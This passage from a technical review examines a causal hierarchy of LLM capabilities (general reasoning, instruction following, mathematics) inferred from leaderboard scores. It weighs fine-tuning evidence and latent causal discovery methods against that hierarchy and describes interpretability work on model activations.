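Since anchoring determines the sign, a negative weight doesn't refute the causal order. But removing the damaged models also worsened the fit in every domain and changed the weight from z₁ to z₂ for Qwen2.5-14B from 1.70 to −0.18. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model well cares mainly about undamaged models, which the causal model fits worst.

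The most consistent result is the difference between Llama and Qwen. On the first reading of the figure, every Qwen model has a higher weight from z₂ to z₃ than every Llama model in all three runs on the second leaderboard, and the gap between the lowest Qwen weight and the highest Llama weight is 0.23, 0.22 and 0.39. This is also the part of the graph that doesn't depend on the anchoring. Jin and colleagues write in their blog post that the six-domain run helps answer the worry that the graph reflects selection bias, in particular the popularity of Qwen. I doubt it helps much, because the two added domains belong to the same two families, so anything that distinguishes Qwen users from Llama users, including the kind of data they train on, would distinguish the new domains in the same way. The runs also share most of their models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between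 independent experiments would be.

### Subjects within one benchmark

MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 57 subjects. Scores on most of them correlate strongly, even when the subjects are unrelated, and Jin and colleagues suggest that a single "knowledge" factor underlies the whole benchmark. They nevertheless also ran HCA on three small groups of MMLU subjects.

For elementary, high-school and college mathematics, the Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B domains gave the lowest MIC, 0.02. The first factor was close to college mathematics, and the other two probably represented elementary and high-school mathematics. The physics run used four domains and had a MIC of 0.05. Conceptual physics came first, followed by two mixtures of high-school and college physics. A third run, on three college-level subjects, gave the order mathematics, electrical engineering, physics.

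Jin and colleagues call the mathematics result counterintuitive. One could defend it, because an arrow means only that an intervention carries over, and training on harder problems may well help with easier ones. But these runs are a weak test, because with three subjects and three factors, any set of scores satisfies x = Gz, and with three domains, HCA has only six constraints to meet and 6³ = 216 combinations to choose from.

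Noise could also produce this order. If most of the models were guessing on college mathematics, their scores on it would be independent of their other scores in every domain, so ICA would return it as a separate source each time. HCA looks for a source that points in the same direction in every domain and puts it first. It would therefore identify college mathematics as the most fundamental capability, with a perfect MIC, even though the test measured nothing. This can't explain the main run, where z₁ draws mostly on two highly correlated benchmarks, but it shows that a low MIC and a place at the top of the graph are not enough to show that a capability is a foundation for other skills.

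Jin and colleagues appear not to have revised the paper since posting it on 12 June 2025, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication. The data for one now exist, because the roughly 2,400 models that Zhang and colleagues scored on the same six benchmarks include families released too late for the original analysis, such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. If a new base model has enough descendants, a researcher could fix the unmixing matrix, the order and the anchors in advance, then test whether the old graph fits the new domain better than the five other orders do.

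## Testing the arrows with fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning experiments can test the graph more directly than leaderboard data can. If instruction following influences mathematical reasoning, then training that improves instruction following should also improve mathematical reasoning, and training that improves only mathematics should not change instruction following. Jin and colleagues ran a small experiment on the first prediction. Several other groups have trained models on mathematics alone for other purposes, and their results are relevant to the second.

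### Training on instructions

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own prompts. IFEval has no reference answers, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write them. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training each model for three epochs (passes through the data) to reproduce those answers. They included Gemma-2-9B, which is not one of the four models in the causal graph, and left out Llama-3.1-8B, which is.

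| Score, in % | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval before training | 12 | 33 | 36 | 16 |
| IFEval after training | 50 | 50 | 55 | 63 |
| MATH Lvl 5 before training | 5 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| MATH Lvl 5 after training | 5 | 28 | 32 | 12 |
| Change in MATH Lvl 5 | 0 | +5 | +3 | −1 |
| Change forecast from the graph | +12 | +17 | +16 | none |

The forecasts in the last row are not in the paper. They are an approximation from its published weights, and they assume that the training acts only on z₂'s source and leaves the other four benchmarks unchanged. Let f be the gain on IFEval and m the gain on MATH. The second factor then rises by 0.93f + 0.77m. The third factor, which is practically the MATH score, rises by w times as much, where w is the weight of the arrow from z₂ to z₃. So m = w(0.93f + 0.77m), and solving for m gives

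m = 0.93wf / (1 − 0.77w).

For Llama-3-8B, with w = 0.27 and f = 38, this is 12 points.

All three observed gains fall well short of what the graph implies. Jin and colleagues write of "substantial improvement on MATH" and count the experiment as support for the arrow, but Llama-3-8B gained 38 points on IFEval and nothing on MATH. The two Qwen models gained between a fifth and a third of the implied amount. Jin and colleagues point out that the Qwen models gained more than Llama-3-8B, which agrees with the larger Qwen weights. This difference would also be expected if a model that solves 5% of the problems has too little mathematical ability for better instruction following to bring out.

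The graph's predictions are more accurate for the other four benchmarks. It predicts that their scores will change by less than 2 points, and most did. The largest exceptions were a 3-point gain on BBH for Llama-3-8B and a 4-point loss on GPQA for Qwen2.5-14B.

As a second test, Jin and colleagues averaged the scores of the leaderboard's instruction-tuned models, leaving out those specialised in mathematics. These averages exceed the base models' MATH scores by 6 points for Llama-3-8B, 10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 26 for Qwen2.5-14B. The gains on IFEval were 41, 28 and 46 points, from which the formula predicts MATH gains of 13, 28 and 40 points. Here the predicted direction is right for every model. However, a general instruction-tuning dataset may well contain mathematics problems, so the MATH gains need not come from following instructions. These models were also on the leaderboard from which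 Jin and colleagues estimated the graph, so they are hardly an independent test of it.

The first arrow in the chain, from general capability to instruction following, has had no such test. Jin and colleagues tried to raise z₁ by fine-tuning on BBH, but the models improved only marginally, even on the same questions. They suggest that z₁ depends more on pretraining compute and is hard to raise by fine-tuning alone. If so, the arrow will be hard to test, because more pretraining changes the base model, and the analysis is supposed to hold the base model constant.

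### Why the effect might be larger than it looks

The experiment could understate the arrow because the models were fine-tuned on the test prompts. Jin and colleagues describe no separate set of prompts for the evaluation. Part of the rise on IFEval may therefore come from memorising those prompts or learning IFEval's particular kinds of constraint, neither of which would help with mathematics. The Qwen results would match the graph only if about 5 of the 17 points and 3.5 of the 19 were real improvement in instruction following. The Llama-3-8B result would match only if none of the 38 points were.

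Models that improve on one set of constraints may not improve on others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with new kinds of constraints, on which leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. Training on a larger and more varied set of constraints helped models follow constraints they had not seen.

The training answers were another handicap, because Jin and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its responses concise and leave out explanations. A model trained on such answers may stop writing out the steps it needs for hard mathematics problems. In that case, the training would have raised z₂ while lowering the part of z₃ that is specific to mathematics. By the published weights, that part would have had to fall by about 10 points for Llama-3-8B, 7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for Qwen2.5-14B. These drops are large, at 0.9 to 2.3 times the typical size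 of the source, though not impossible for a training set that discourages explanation.

SFT can damage other skills even without such a handicap. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one part of IFEval and tested them on another. SFT on answers from a larger model gave the biggest gains in instruction following, but also the biggest average losses on other tasks. RL improved instruction following without noticeable losses. This design avoids the two main problems of Jin and colleagues' experiment. But the main comparison averages the scores on the other tasks, which include MATH and tests of knowledge, arithmetic and safety, so it does not show whether mathematics improved.

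Two other RL studies did find some transfer to mathematics. In *VerIF* (2025), RL on instruction following did not harm general performance and sometimes improved it, for example on BBH and on GSM8K's word problems. The improvement on GSM8K fits the arrow, but the graph gives little reason to expect a gain on BBH.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares four RL runs that differ in their prompts and in how they reward answers. In one run, the model trained on chat prompts and a second model rated its replies without seeing reference answers. The trained model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Final scores across the four runs ranged from 77.6% to 81.0%.

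Jin and colleagues explain their arrow by the need to interpret the problem and format the answer correctly. Formatting can account for little of the gain in the chat run, because before training the model lost only 1.8% of the problems by reasoning correctly and then misformatting the answer. In the four RL runs, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Formatting may matter more on the leaderboard, where the scoring is strict and many of the models are weaker.

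The same study shows why a gain in mathematics after instruction training is weak evidence by itself. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 24.4 points after training on mathematics, 25.7 after training on web prompts, and 23.8 after training on chat, although the mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. If nearly any RL run improves nearly any test with checkable answers, an experiment on the arrow needs a comparison group with the same amount of training on something else. Jin and colleagues had no such group, so even the small Qwen gains could be a general effect of learning to produce complete answers.

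### Training on mathematics

For the second prediction, the graph's weights imply that a 10-point gain on MATH from z₃ alone should lower IFEval by about 9 points, as calculated earlier, although the factor names suggest that mathematical training leaves instruction following unchanged. If IFEval stays level while MATH rises, the weights imply that the training also raised z₂. Jin and colleagues did not attempt this experiment, and they describe improving mathematical reasoning alone as an open question.

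Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using the same problems for SFT and RL. For SFT, they kept only the correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote them with or without long "thinking" first. For RL, they rewarded correct final answers.

| Score, in % | MATH500 | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond |
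|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.4 | 69.2 | 42.6 |
| SFT, answers with thinking | 85.0 | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| SFT, answers without thinking | 77.2 | 41.4 | 48.7 |
| RL | 87.8 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

The SFT model that learned from long thinking and the RL model ended less than 3 points apart in mathematics but 28 points apart on IFEval. So even with one base model and one set of problems, the effect of better mathematics on instruction following depends on how the model was trained. An arrow between capabilities can't explain this difference unless each training method also acts directly on several capabilities. That is plausible, but it would make the graph a poor guide to what a developer's next fine-tuning run will do.

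Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and again found that RL-trained models kept or improved their other skills, while SFT models often lost them. They attribute this to SFT pushing a model further from its original state than RL does, but not all of their measurements support this. On tasks that need little reasoning, which include IFEval, internal activations shifted by an average of 38.2 for the SFT model with thinking and 36.9 for the RL model, nearly the same despite the gap in IFEval scores.

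Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result for RL in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. A program checks whether the model followed the instructions. They trained four base models from the Qwen2.5 family on mathematics in three ways.

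| Base model | Measure, in % | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All instructions obeyed | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| | Mathematics | 1.2 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All instructions obeyed | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| | Mathematics | 13.6 | 23.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | All instructions obeyed | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| | Mathematics | 18.9 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
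| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All instructions obeyed | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| | Mathematics | 20.7 | 29.1 | 40.7 | 32.6 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning trades off against instruction following. All twelve trained models followed fewer instructions than their base models, but most of the drops are too small to mean much, because a score near 10% on 420 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The clear drops were in Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of these models that is also in Jin and colleagues' graph. When the researchers added a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer, that model's instruction-following score after RL was 14.5%, close to where it began, and its mathematics score still rose to 24.8%.

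The loss seems to have much to do with the length of the answers. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a small reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model followed every instruction on 19.1% of problems, up from 17.1%, but its mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it followed every instruction on only 14.3% of problems, but its mathematics score rose to 39.8%. In another test, which involved no training, they repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but solved 63.8% of the problems instead of 70.0%. So at least some of the models that failed to follow the instructions were able to, and had probably lost track of them over a long solution.

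Instruction following may therefore be more than one capability. IFEval uses general requests, whereas MathIF tests whether a model can follow instructions while solving a hard problem. RL on mathematics could weaken only the second ability, which would explain the two studies' different results, but their base models and training runs also differed.

### Effects on other kinds of reasoning

In the published chain, mathematics comes last and influences no other capability, yet training on it often improves other reasoning. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics raised the score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions by 15 points.

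In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found transfer in a more controlled setting. They trained over 100 models of one and four billion parameters from scratch, so they knew everything each model had been trained on. (Two of the researchers, Kakade and Zhang, also worked on the causal graph.) For one of the smaller models, RL on mathematics raised the average mathematics score from 12.8% to 17.5%. It raised the average on code, logic, table and common-sense questions by nearly as much, from 23.8% to 28.2%.

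With 100,000 mathematics examples, scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four epochs of SFT and then declined, while mathematics scores kept improving until about the eighth epoch. A linear arrow has a single weight, so it cannot represent an effect that helps at first and harms later. The study did not test instruction following, so it bears only on whether mathematics belongs at the end of the chain.

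Even the direction of transfer can depend on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 of Huan and colleagues' problems. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The two models weren't fully comparable, since Gemma had already been through instruction tuning and Qwen had not. Still, the result supports Jin and colleagues' advice to name the base model when reporting the effects of a fine-tuning method.

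Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism without arrows between capabilities. In their account, a model first chooses a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. Training therefore helps tasks that need a favoured strategy and harms those that need a suppressed one. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in the Qwen model's answers fell from 3.24 per question before training to 2.66 after, as the theory would suggest. If they are right, whether mathematical training helps another skill depends on the particular problems in the training set and the habits of the base model, so an arrow between the two may have no stable weight to estimate.

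### What the leaderboard says about fine-tuning in general

Jin and colleagues also estimated the average effect of fine-tuning from the leaderboard itself. Let Y be a benchmark score, T whether a model is fine-tuned, and X the logarithm of its pretraining compute. They used the adjustment formula

E[Y | do(T)] = ∫ E[Y | T, X = x] p(x) dx,

which compares fine-tuned and pretrained models at each level of compute and then averages over the levels. The "do" marks an intervention, so the left-hand side is the average score if somebody fine-tuned every model, or none.

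The estimates are +13.9 points for IFEval, +3.7 for MATH Lvl 5, +1.6 for MUSR, −0.9 for BBH, −2.2 for GPQA and −4.4 for MMLU-Pro. Qwen models gain more than Llama models in mathematics and instruction following, and lose more in general reasoning. The MATH estimate is fragile, since the S-shaped curves that Jin and colleagues fitted to official releases gave only +0.7.

After fine-tuning, scores rose by 13.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 points on MATH. These gains don't establish that each point on IFEval brings about a quarter of a point on MATH. "Fine-tuning" here covers everything that developers did to their models, including training on mathematics, so the two gains could have come from separate parts of the training data.

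Jin and colleagues' warning that researchers may prefer Qwen for mathematical work applies to these estimates, which are causal only under conditional ignorability. Here, that condition requires developers to give different base models the same mix of fine-tuning. Suppose that training on mathematics adds 10 points on MATH to any model and other training adds nothing. If 60% of Qwen developers and 20% of Llama developers train on mathematics, the average effect is 6 points for Qwen and 2 for Llama, so Qwen appears to respond three times as well. Jin and colleagues consider the condition hard to defend in practice and leave the problem open. Their IFEval experiment avoids the problem because they gave every base model the same training themselves.

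### An experiment that could settle the order

A better experiment would copy each of the four base models in the graph and divide the copies into three groups. It would train the first group on varied instructions that share no prompts with the tests, the second on mathematics, and the third, as a control, on something unrelated such as translation. Each group would need both SFT and RL versions, because the two methods have such different side effects, and several runs of each version to measure the noise. The SFT answers should be of normal length.

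The formula above supplies the forecasts. Every 10 points gained on IFEval should bring 3 to 4 points on MATH Lvl 5 for the two Llama models and 9 to 10 for the two Qwen models, over and above any gain in the control group. Marking the mathematics answers twice, once by the leaderboard's strict rules and once for content alone, would help to separate the main explanations for why the two scores move together:

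| Explanation | Effect of instruction training on MATH, strict marking | Effect when only content counts |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions helps a model to reason mathematically | Gain | Gain |
| MATH Lvl 5 partly measures formatting | Gain | Little or none |
| Developers tend to train both skills together | Little or none | Little or none |

The mathematics group would then test the direction of the arrow. If mathematical training improved performance on new instructions as much as instruction training improved mathematics, there would be no reason to put either skill first. These experiments don't need a large laboratory. Fu and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters on 16 graphics processors.

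## Other causal models of hierarchy, and methods for model activations

If such experiments showed that each skill helps the other, or that neither does, the three-factor chain would be wrong and the correlations between scores would need another explanation. One alternative is a latent hierarchical model, which combines the two meanings of hierarchy. In this model, broad factors cause narrower ones, and in the simplest version only the narrowest factors directly affect scores. For example, a general reasoning ability might influence separate abilities in mathematics, science and instruction following, each of which affects scores on a few tests of its own.

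In the linear version, each score x and each narrow factor L has an equation of the same form:

x = bL + e
L = cP + u

Here P is the broader factor above L, and e and u are independent noise terms. HCA lets every factor affect every benchmark and has no noise term. In a latent hierarchical model, each test depends directly on only one or a few factors, which restricts the correlations the model can produce.

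### Grouping tests by their correlations

Suppose one ability explains the correlations between four tests, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each correlation is the product of two loadings:

| | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The first row is 1.125 times the second, so 0.63 × 0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56 = 0. Psychologists call this difference of products a tetrad. With a single ability, the tetrad is zero no matter how you divide the four tests into pairs.

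Now suppose that tests 1 and 2 measure mathematics, tests 3 and 4 measure language, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. All four numbers in the table halve, and the tetrad is still zero. But setting tests 1 and 3 against tests 2 and 4 gives a different result:

| | Test 2 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Test 3 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Here 0.72 × 0.42 − 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.23. Only the division that keeps each ability's tests together gives zero, so an analyst who didn't know what the tests measured could still work out how to group them. Four tests leave some doubt, because a single ability behind all four, plus extra overlap between tests 3 and 4, would give the same correlations.

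A table has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of a single row. In *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, Huang, Low and colleagues (2022) use a more general rule: the rank of the table of covariances between two sets of tests equals the smallest number of latent factors that separate the sets. Factors separate two sets if the sets would be uncorrelated among models with identical values on those factors. One factor separates the mathematics tests from the language tests, but it takes two to separate tests 1 and 3 from tests 2 and 4. The algorithm groups the tests, places a latent factor above each group, and repeats the search on the new factors, using each factor's tests to represent it.

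The same rule can test for a chain. If a general factor influences abilities A, B and C with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations are 0.56 for A and B, 0.42 for B and C, and 0.48 for A and C. In a pure chain from A to B to C, the correlation between A and C would have to be 0.56 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24. But HCA also includes a direct arrow from A to C, which lets its graph match 0.48. Correlations among three abilities therefore can't distinguish HCA's graph from a general factor with no arrows between the abilities. A fourth ability would help, because a general factor above four abilities has to satisfy tetrad constraints.

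Ranks also contain little information about causal direction. A chain from A to B to C, the reverse chain, and a graph in which B causes both A and C all produce the same ranks. The method of Huang and colleagues returns the set of graphs it can't distinguish. It can orient arrows where two unconnected factors both influence a third, but HCA's graph has no factors arranged this way.

### Directions from non-Gaussian scores

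Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure*, recover the directions by assuming that the noise terms are non-Gaussian. In the earlier example of two capabilities, A := ε_A and B := 0.6A + 0.8ε_B. Give each capability two tests, each equal to the capability plus its own noise. To check whether A comes first, subtract 0.6 times one test of A from a test of B:

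(B + noise) − 0.6(A + noise) = 0.8ε_B + noise.

The result is independent of the second test of A. Subtracting 0.6 times a test of B from a test of A checks the opposite order and leaves 0.64ε_A − 0.48ε_B + noise. This is uncorrelated with the second test of B but not independent of it, unless everything is Gaussian, so A comes first. If an unlisted factor had caused both capabilities, both checks would have failed.

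The method can thus find a causal order within a single domain, which HCA cannot. It can do this because some of the tests are "pure", meaning that only one capability directly affects each one.

Xie and colleagues tried their algorithm on one real dataset, nine measures of multitasking from 202 people. The algorithm grouped the measures under three factors (speed, error and question) and placed a multitasking factor above them. Psychologists had already proposed a model with this structure, but that model is also statistical, and no experiment has established the true graph.

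### Non-linear and discrete hierarchies

Accuracy can't be linear in ability over its whole range, so a method for benchmarks should allow nonlinear relationships. In *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, Prashant, Ng and colleagues (2025) replace the covariances with slopes, which measure how the expected result on each test in one set changes with each result in the other. They prove that the rank of the table of these slopes again equals the number of separating factors. Their algorithm trains a neural network to imitate the data while learning which arrows to include. It penalizes any factor with fewer than two pure children (variables whose only direct cause is that factor).

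It also requires all the tests below a factor to be the same number of steps from it. This rules out Jin and colleagues' chain in advance, because if instruction following has its own tests and also influences mathematical reasoning, its own tests are one step away and the mathematics tests are two steps away.

On real data, Prashant and colleagues fitted a graph with 62 latent variables to images of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the correct graph for such images, so they checked the result indirectly. They coloured the digits so that colour predicted the digit in training, and reversed that relationship in the test. A simple classifier that used the learned factors was right 97.9% of the time, against 91.6% for the best of three other methods. When all the test digits were blue, one of the other methods did slightly better, with 76.6% against 75.3%.

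In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that each concept has a limited number of states. This could suit individual benchmark questions, which a model answers either correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a model either has a capability or lacks it, and this alone sets its chance of success on each of four questions. The 16 proportions in a table of the four possible results on questions 1 and 2 against the four on questions 3 and 4 then form a matrix of rank 2, because the capability has two states. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, using a stricter kind of rank that allows no negative numbers.

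They demonstrate the idea on an image generator, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Adding "dog" to the prompt produced a dog only if they added it at the first step, while "wide eyes" still worked when added at step 5, so they placed "dog" higher in the hierarchy. They say their theorems don't directly guarantee anything about such generators.

The theorems also exclude triangles, which are three latent variables with an arrow between every pair. HCA's three-factor graph is a triangle. *Some General Identification Results for Linear Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure*, a 2023 conference paper, relaxes this restriction for linear models, along with the assumptions of a tree-shaped graph and non-Gaussian noise.

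| Method | Relations | Main requirement for each latent factor | Results on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Linear | Two pure children and two other neighbours | 70% of test groups correct with 2,000 samples, 86% with 10,000 |
| Xie and colleagues | Linear, non-Gaussian | Two pure children, and three neighbours in all | Whole graph correct in 70% to 90% of runs with 1,000 samples, all runs with 10,000 |
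| Prashant and colleagues | Non-linear, in strict layers | Two pure children | F1 from 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Kong and colleagues | Discrete | More children and neighbours the more states it has; no triangles | F1 from 0.73 to 1.00 |

A factor's neighbours are its direct causes and effects. F1 is 1 when a method finds every true arrow and no false ones. In most of these simulations, the data came from a model that met the method's assumptions, so the results are closer to an upper limit on performance with leaderboard data than to a forecast of it.

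### What the methods need from evaluation data

The conditions of Xie and colleagues require at least five tests for a pure chain of three capabilities: two for the first, one for the second and two for the third. The second needs fewer because the other two capabilities count as its neighbours, and the third also counts as its pure child. The Open LLM Leaderboard has six benchmarks, but only one for mathematics, the third capability in the chain of Jin and colleagues. With HCA's direct arrow from the first capability to the third, instruction following, the second capability, would also need two tests. The stricter conditions of Huang and colleagues require eight tests for the pure chain: three for the first capability, two for the second and three for the third.

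Splitting the benchmarks would provide more tests. Kearns obtained 19 scores from BBH alone, and an analyst could also divide MATH Lvl 5 by subject, IFEval by type of instruction and MUSR by type of puzzle. Scores on the smaller tests would be noisier, with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points on a test of 50 questions. These causal models have a noise term, so the errors need not bias the result, but the analyst would need more language models to get a clear answer. The largest domain on the leaderboard has 332 language models, fewer than in any of the simulations with linear models. Pooling the domains would give thousands, but the base model would again be a common cause.

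Having more subtasks also doesn't guarantee that any of them is a pure test of one skill. Every subject in MATH Lvl 5 requires the same answer format, so if formatting affects the scores directly, none of the subjects is a pure test of mathematics. An evaluation designed to separate the two would vary the skill and the format independently. For example, it could pose the same mathematics problems as both multiple choice and free text, and test formatting on tasks without mathematics.

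### General factors and mutual reinforcement

Psychologists have several models of why abilities correlate, and they differ in what an intervention should do. A second-order model is a latent hierarchy with one general factor at the top, which affects tests only through the narrow abilities. Suppose a narrow ability is L = 0.8P + 0.6u, where P is the general factor, and two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 on L. Then

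x₁ = 0.72P + 0.54u + e₁
x₂ = 0.40P + 0.30u + e₂.

In both tests, the general and specific parts are in the ratio 4 to 3. A bifactor model lets this ratio differ between tests by giving each test one loading on the general factor and another on a specific factor independent of it. For nine tests in three groups, that makes 18 loadings instead of the second-order model's 12. A bifactor model therefore fits any data at least as well as the second-order model, so a better fit alone is little reason to prefer it.

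The mutualism model has no general factor at all. It assumes that skills strengthen one another as they develop. In a simple version with three skills, the final levels satisfy

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2(x₂ + x₃)

and the matching equations for x₂ and x₃. K₁ is the level that the first skill would reach without help from the others. If K₁, K₂ and K₃ are independent and equally variable, solving the equations gives a correlation of exactly 0.5 between every pair of skills. A general factor with a loading of 0.71 on each skill would produce the same correlations, so factor analysis would report a general ability that doesn't exist.

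The models separate when somebody trains one skill:

| Model | Effect on mathematics of improving only instruction following | Effect on instruction following of improving only mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order or bifactor | None | None |
| The chain of Jin and colleagues, going by the factor names | Some | None |
| Mutualism | Gain | Gain |

In the mutualism example, an intervention on K₁ that adds 10 points to the first skill adds 2.5 points to each of the others.

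The fine-tuning experiments don't clearly favour any of the three. Llama-3-8B improved greatly on IFEval but not on MATH Lvl 5, as a second-order or bifactor model predicts, while the small gains of the Qwen models fit the other two rows. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved science and code scores, which looks like mutualism or like training that affected a general factor. The large drop in IFEval after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics would require a negative influence, but the usual mutualism model has only positive ones.

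Mutualism also predicts that correlations between skills grow during training. Researchers could test this with checkpoints from different stages of many training runs that used the same amount of computation, but not with a leaderboard of finished models.

### Recovering concepts from activations

A leaderboard records only what a model answers. Researchers with access to the model itself can also read and change its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) adapt causal representation learning to this setting by trying to recover only a few chosen concepts. The usual aim is to recover every latent variable, which takes about as many datasets with different distributions as there are variables.

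They define a concept as a direction in the latent space. If a is the direction and Z the latent representation of an image or text, the concept's value is v = a·Z. For redness, v would be how red the object in an image is. The data consist of one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones, each of which keeps items whose value appears to be near some level b. The filter may be imprecise, with a Gaussian error of variance σ². Comparing how common an item is in a filtered dataset and in the unfiltered one gives

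log(p_b/p) = −(v − b)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The unknown distribution of Z has cancelled out. From this one comparison, an analyst can tell how far v is from b but not whether it is above or below. A second filter at a level b′ settles that, because the difference between the two comparisons is

(b − b′)v/σ² + constant,

which is v itself up to scale and shift. One concept therefore takes three datasets. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n concepts typically take n + 2, if the filters are varied enough, so five concepts take seven datasets even when there are 1,000 latent variables. The function from latent variables to data can be non-linear, as long as different latent values never produce the same data. The theorem doesn't recover any arrows between the concepts, so it couldn't establish a causal order.

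On simulated data with two to four concepts, the recovered values matched the true ones with an average R² between 0.94 and 0.99. The experiment on a language model is a weaker test of the theory. Rajendran and colleagues assumed that LLaMA-7B represents truthfulness as a direction, and tried to improve an existing technique for steering the model along it. The technique averages the difference in activations between true and false answers to the same questions, and adds the result to the activations while the model runs. Their version gives more weight to questions similar to the current one.

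| | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, in % | Loss on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7 | 2.16 |
| Average difference | 28.8 | 2.41 |
| Weighted by similarity | 29.5 | 2.61 |

The weighted version scored 0.7 points higher than the plain average but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Neither result is evidence about whether n + 2 datasets are enough to find a concept in a real language model.

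Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions without labelled or filtered data, and represent each activation as a combination of a few of them. Sparsity can resolve the rotation problem in simple cases. If every text involves only one of two concepts, the activations lie along two lines, and any pair of directions other than those lines would need both coordinates to describe some activations. But sparsity can also obscure a hierarchy. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so an accurate description uses two directions, "animal" and "dog". A sparser description uses a single direction for "dog, including animal" and keeps "animal" for the other animals, so no direction is active for all animals.

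*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) relies on interventions instead of an identifiability theorem. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," which Ottawa correctly completes. The prompt never mentions the country that links each city to its capital. To test whether the model infers the country as an intermediate step, they ran it on two prompts about different countries and copied the output of selected attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) from one run into the other.

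The test is most informative when the two prompts ask for different things. Suppose the first asks for the capital of a city's country, and the second asks for the telephone code of a university's country. If the heads copied from the second prompt into the first represent only the country, the model should favour the capital of the second prompt's country, which answers neither prompt. Copying one pair of heads in layer 24 moved that capital into the top ten answers at least 73% of the time and to first place more than 40% of the time. Before the copying, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The much less accurate 2B version of the model had a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

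The study also trained small two-layer models from scratch to add a number k that they had to infer from examples. The models' representations of different values of k lay almost exactly on a line, and moving along the line changed the number the model added. These interventions are far more precise than fine-tuning because they change only one component of the network. But they establish the order of steps within one answer, from country to capital, and don't show whether training one capability would improve another.

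None of the studies described here matches a capability factor inferred from benchmark scores to a mechanism inside a model. The two kinds of variable also differ in how they vary, since a model's representation of a country changes from prompt to prompt, while a capability factor has one value per model.

Researchers could connect them by studying many descendants of one base model, because the components of these models correspond to one another. They would first look for a component whose effect on the answers is larger in models with a higher z₂. They would then copy that component's activations from a model with a high z₂ into one with a low z₂ and check whether IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 scores both rise by the amounts the graph implies. Success would also help determine how much of z₁ belongs in z₂, which the scores alone do not determine. If a component tracked one version of z₂ much better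 than the others, that would be a reason to prefer that version.

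## Uses in capability evaluation

A capability factor with no known mechanism could still be useful if it helped evaluators predict or interpret scores. Jin and colleagues suggest several such uses. The best-tested ones need only the grouping of models by base model. Explaining where a gain came from depends most on the causal graph and has the least support.

### Filling in missing scores

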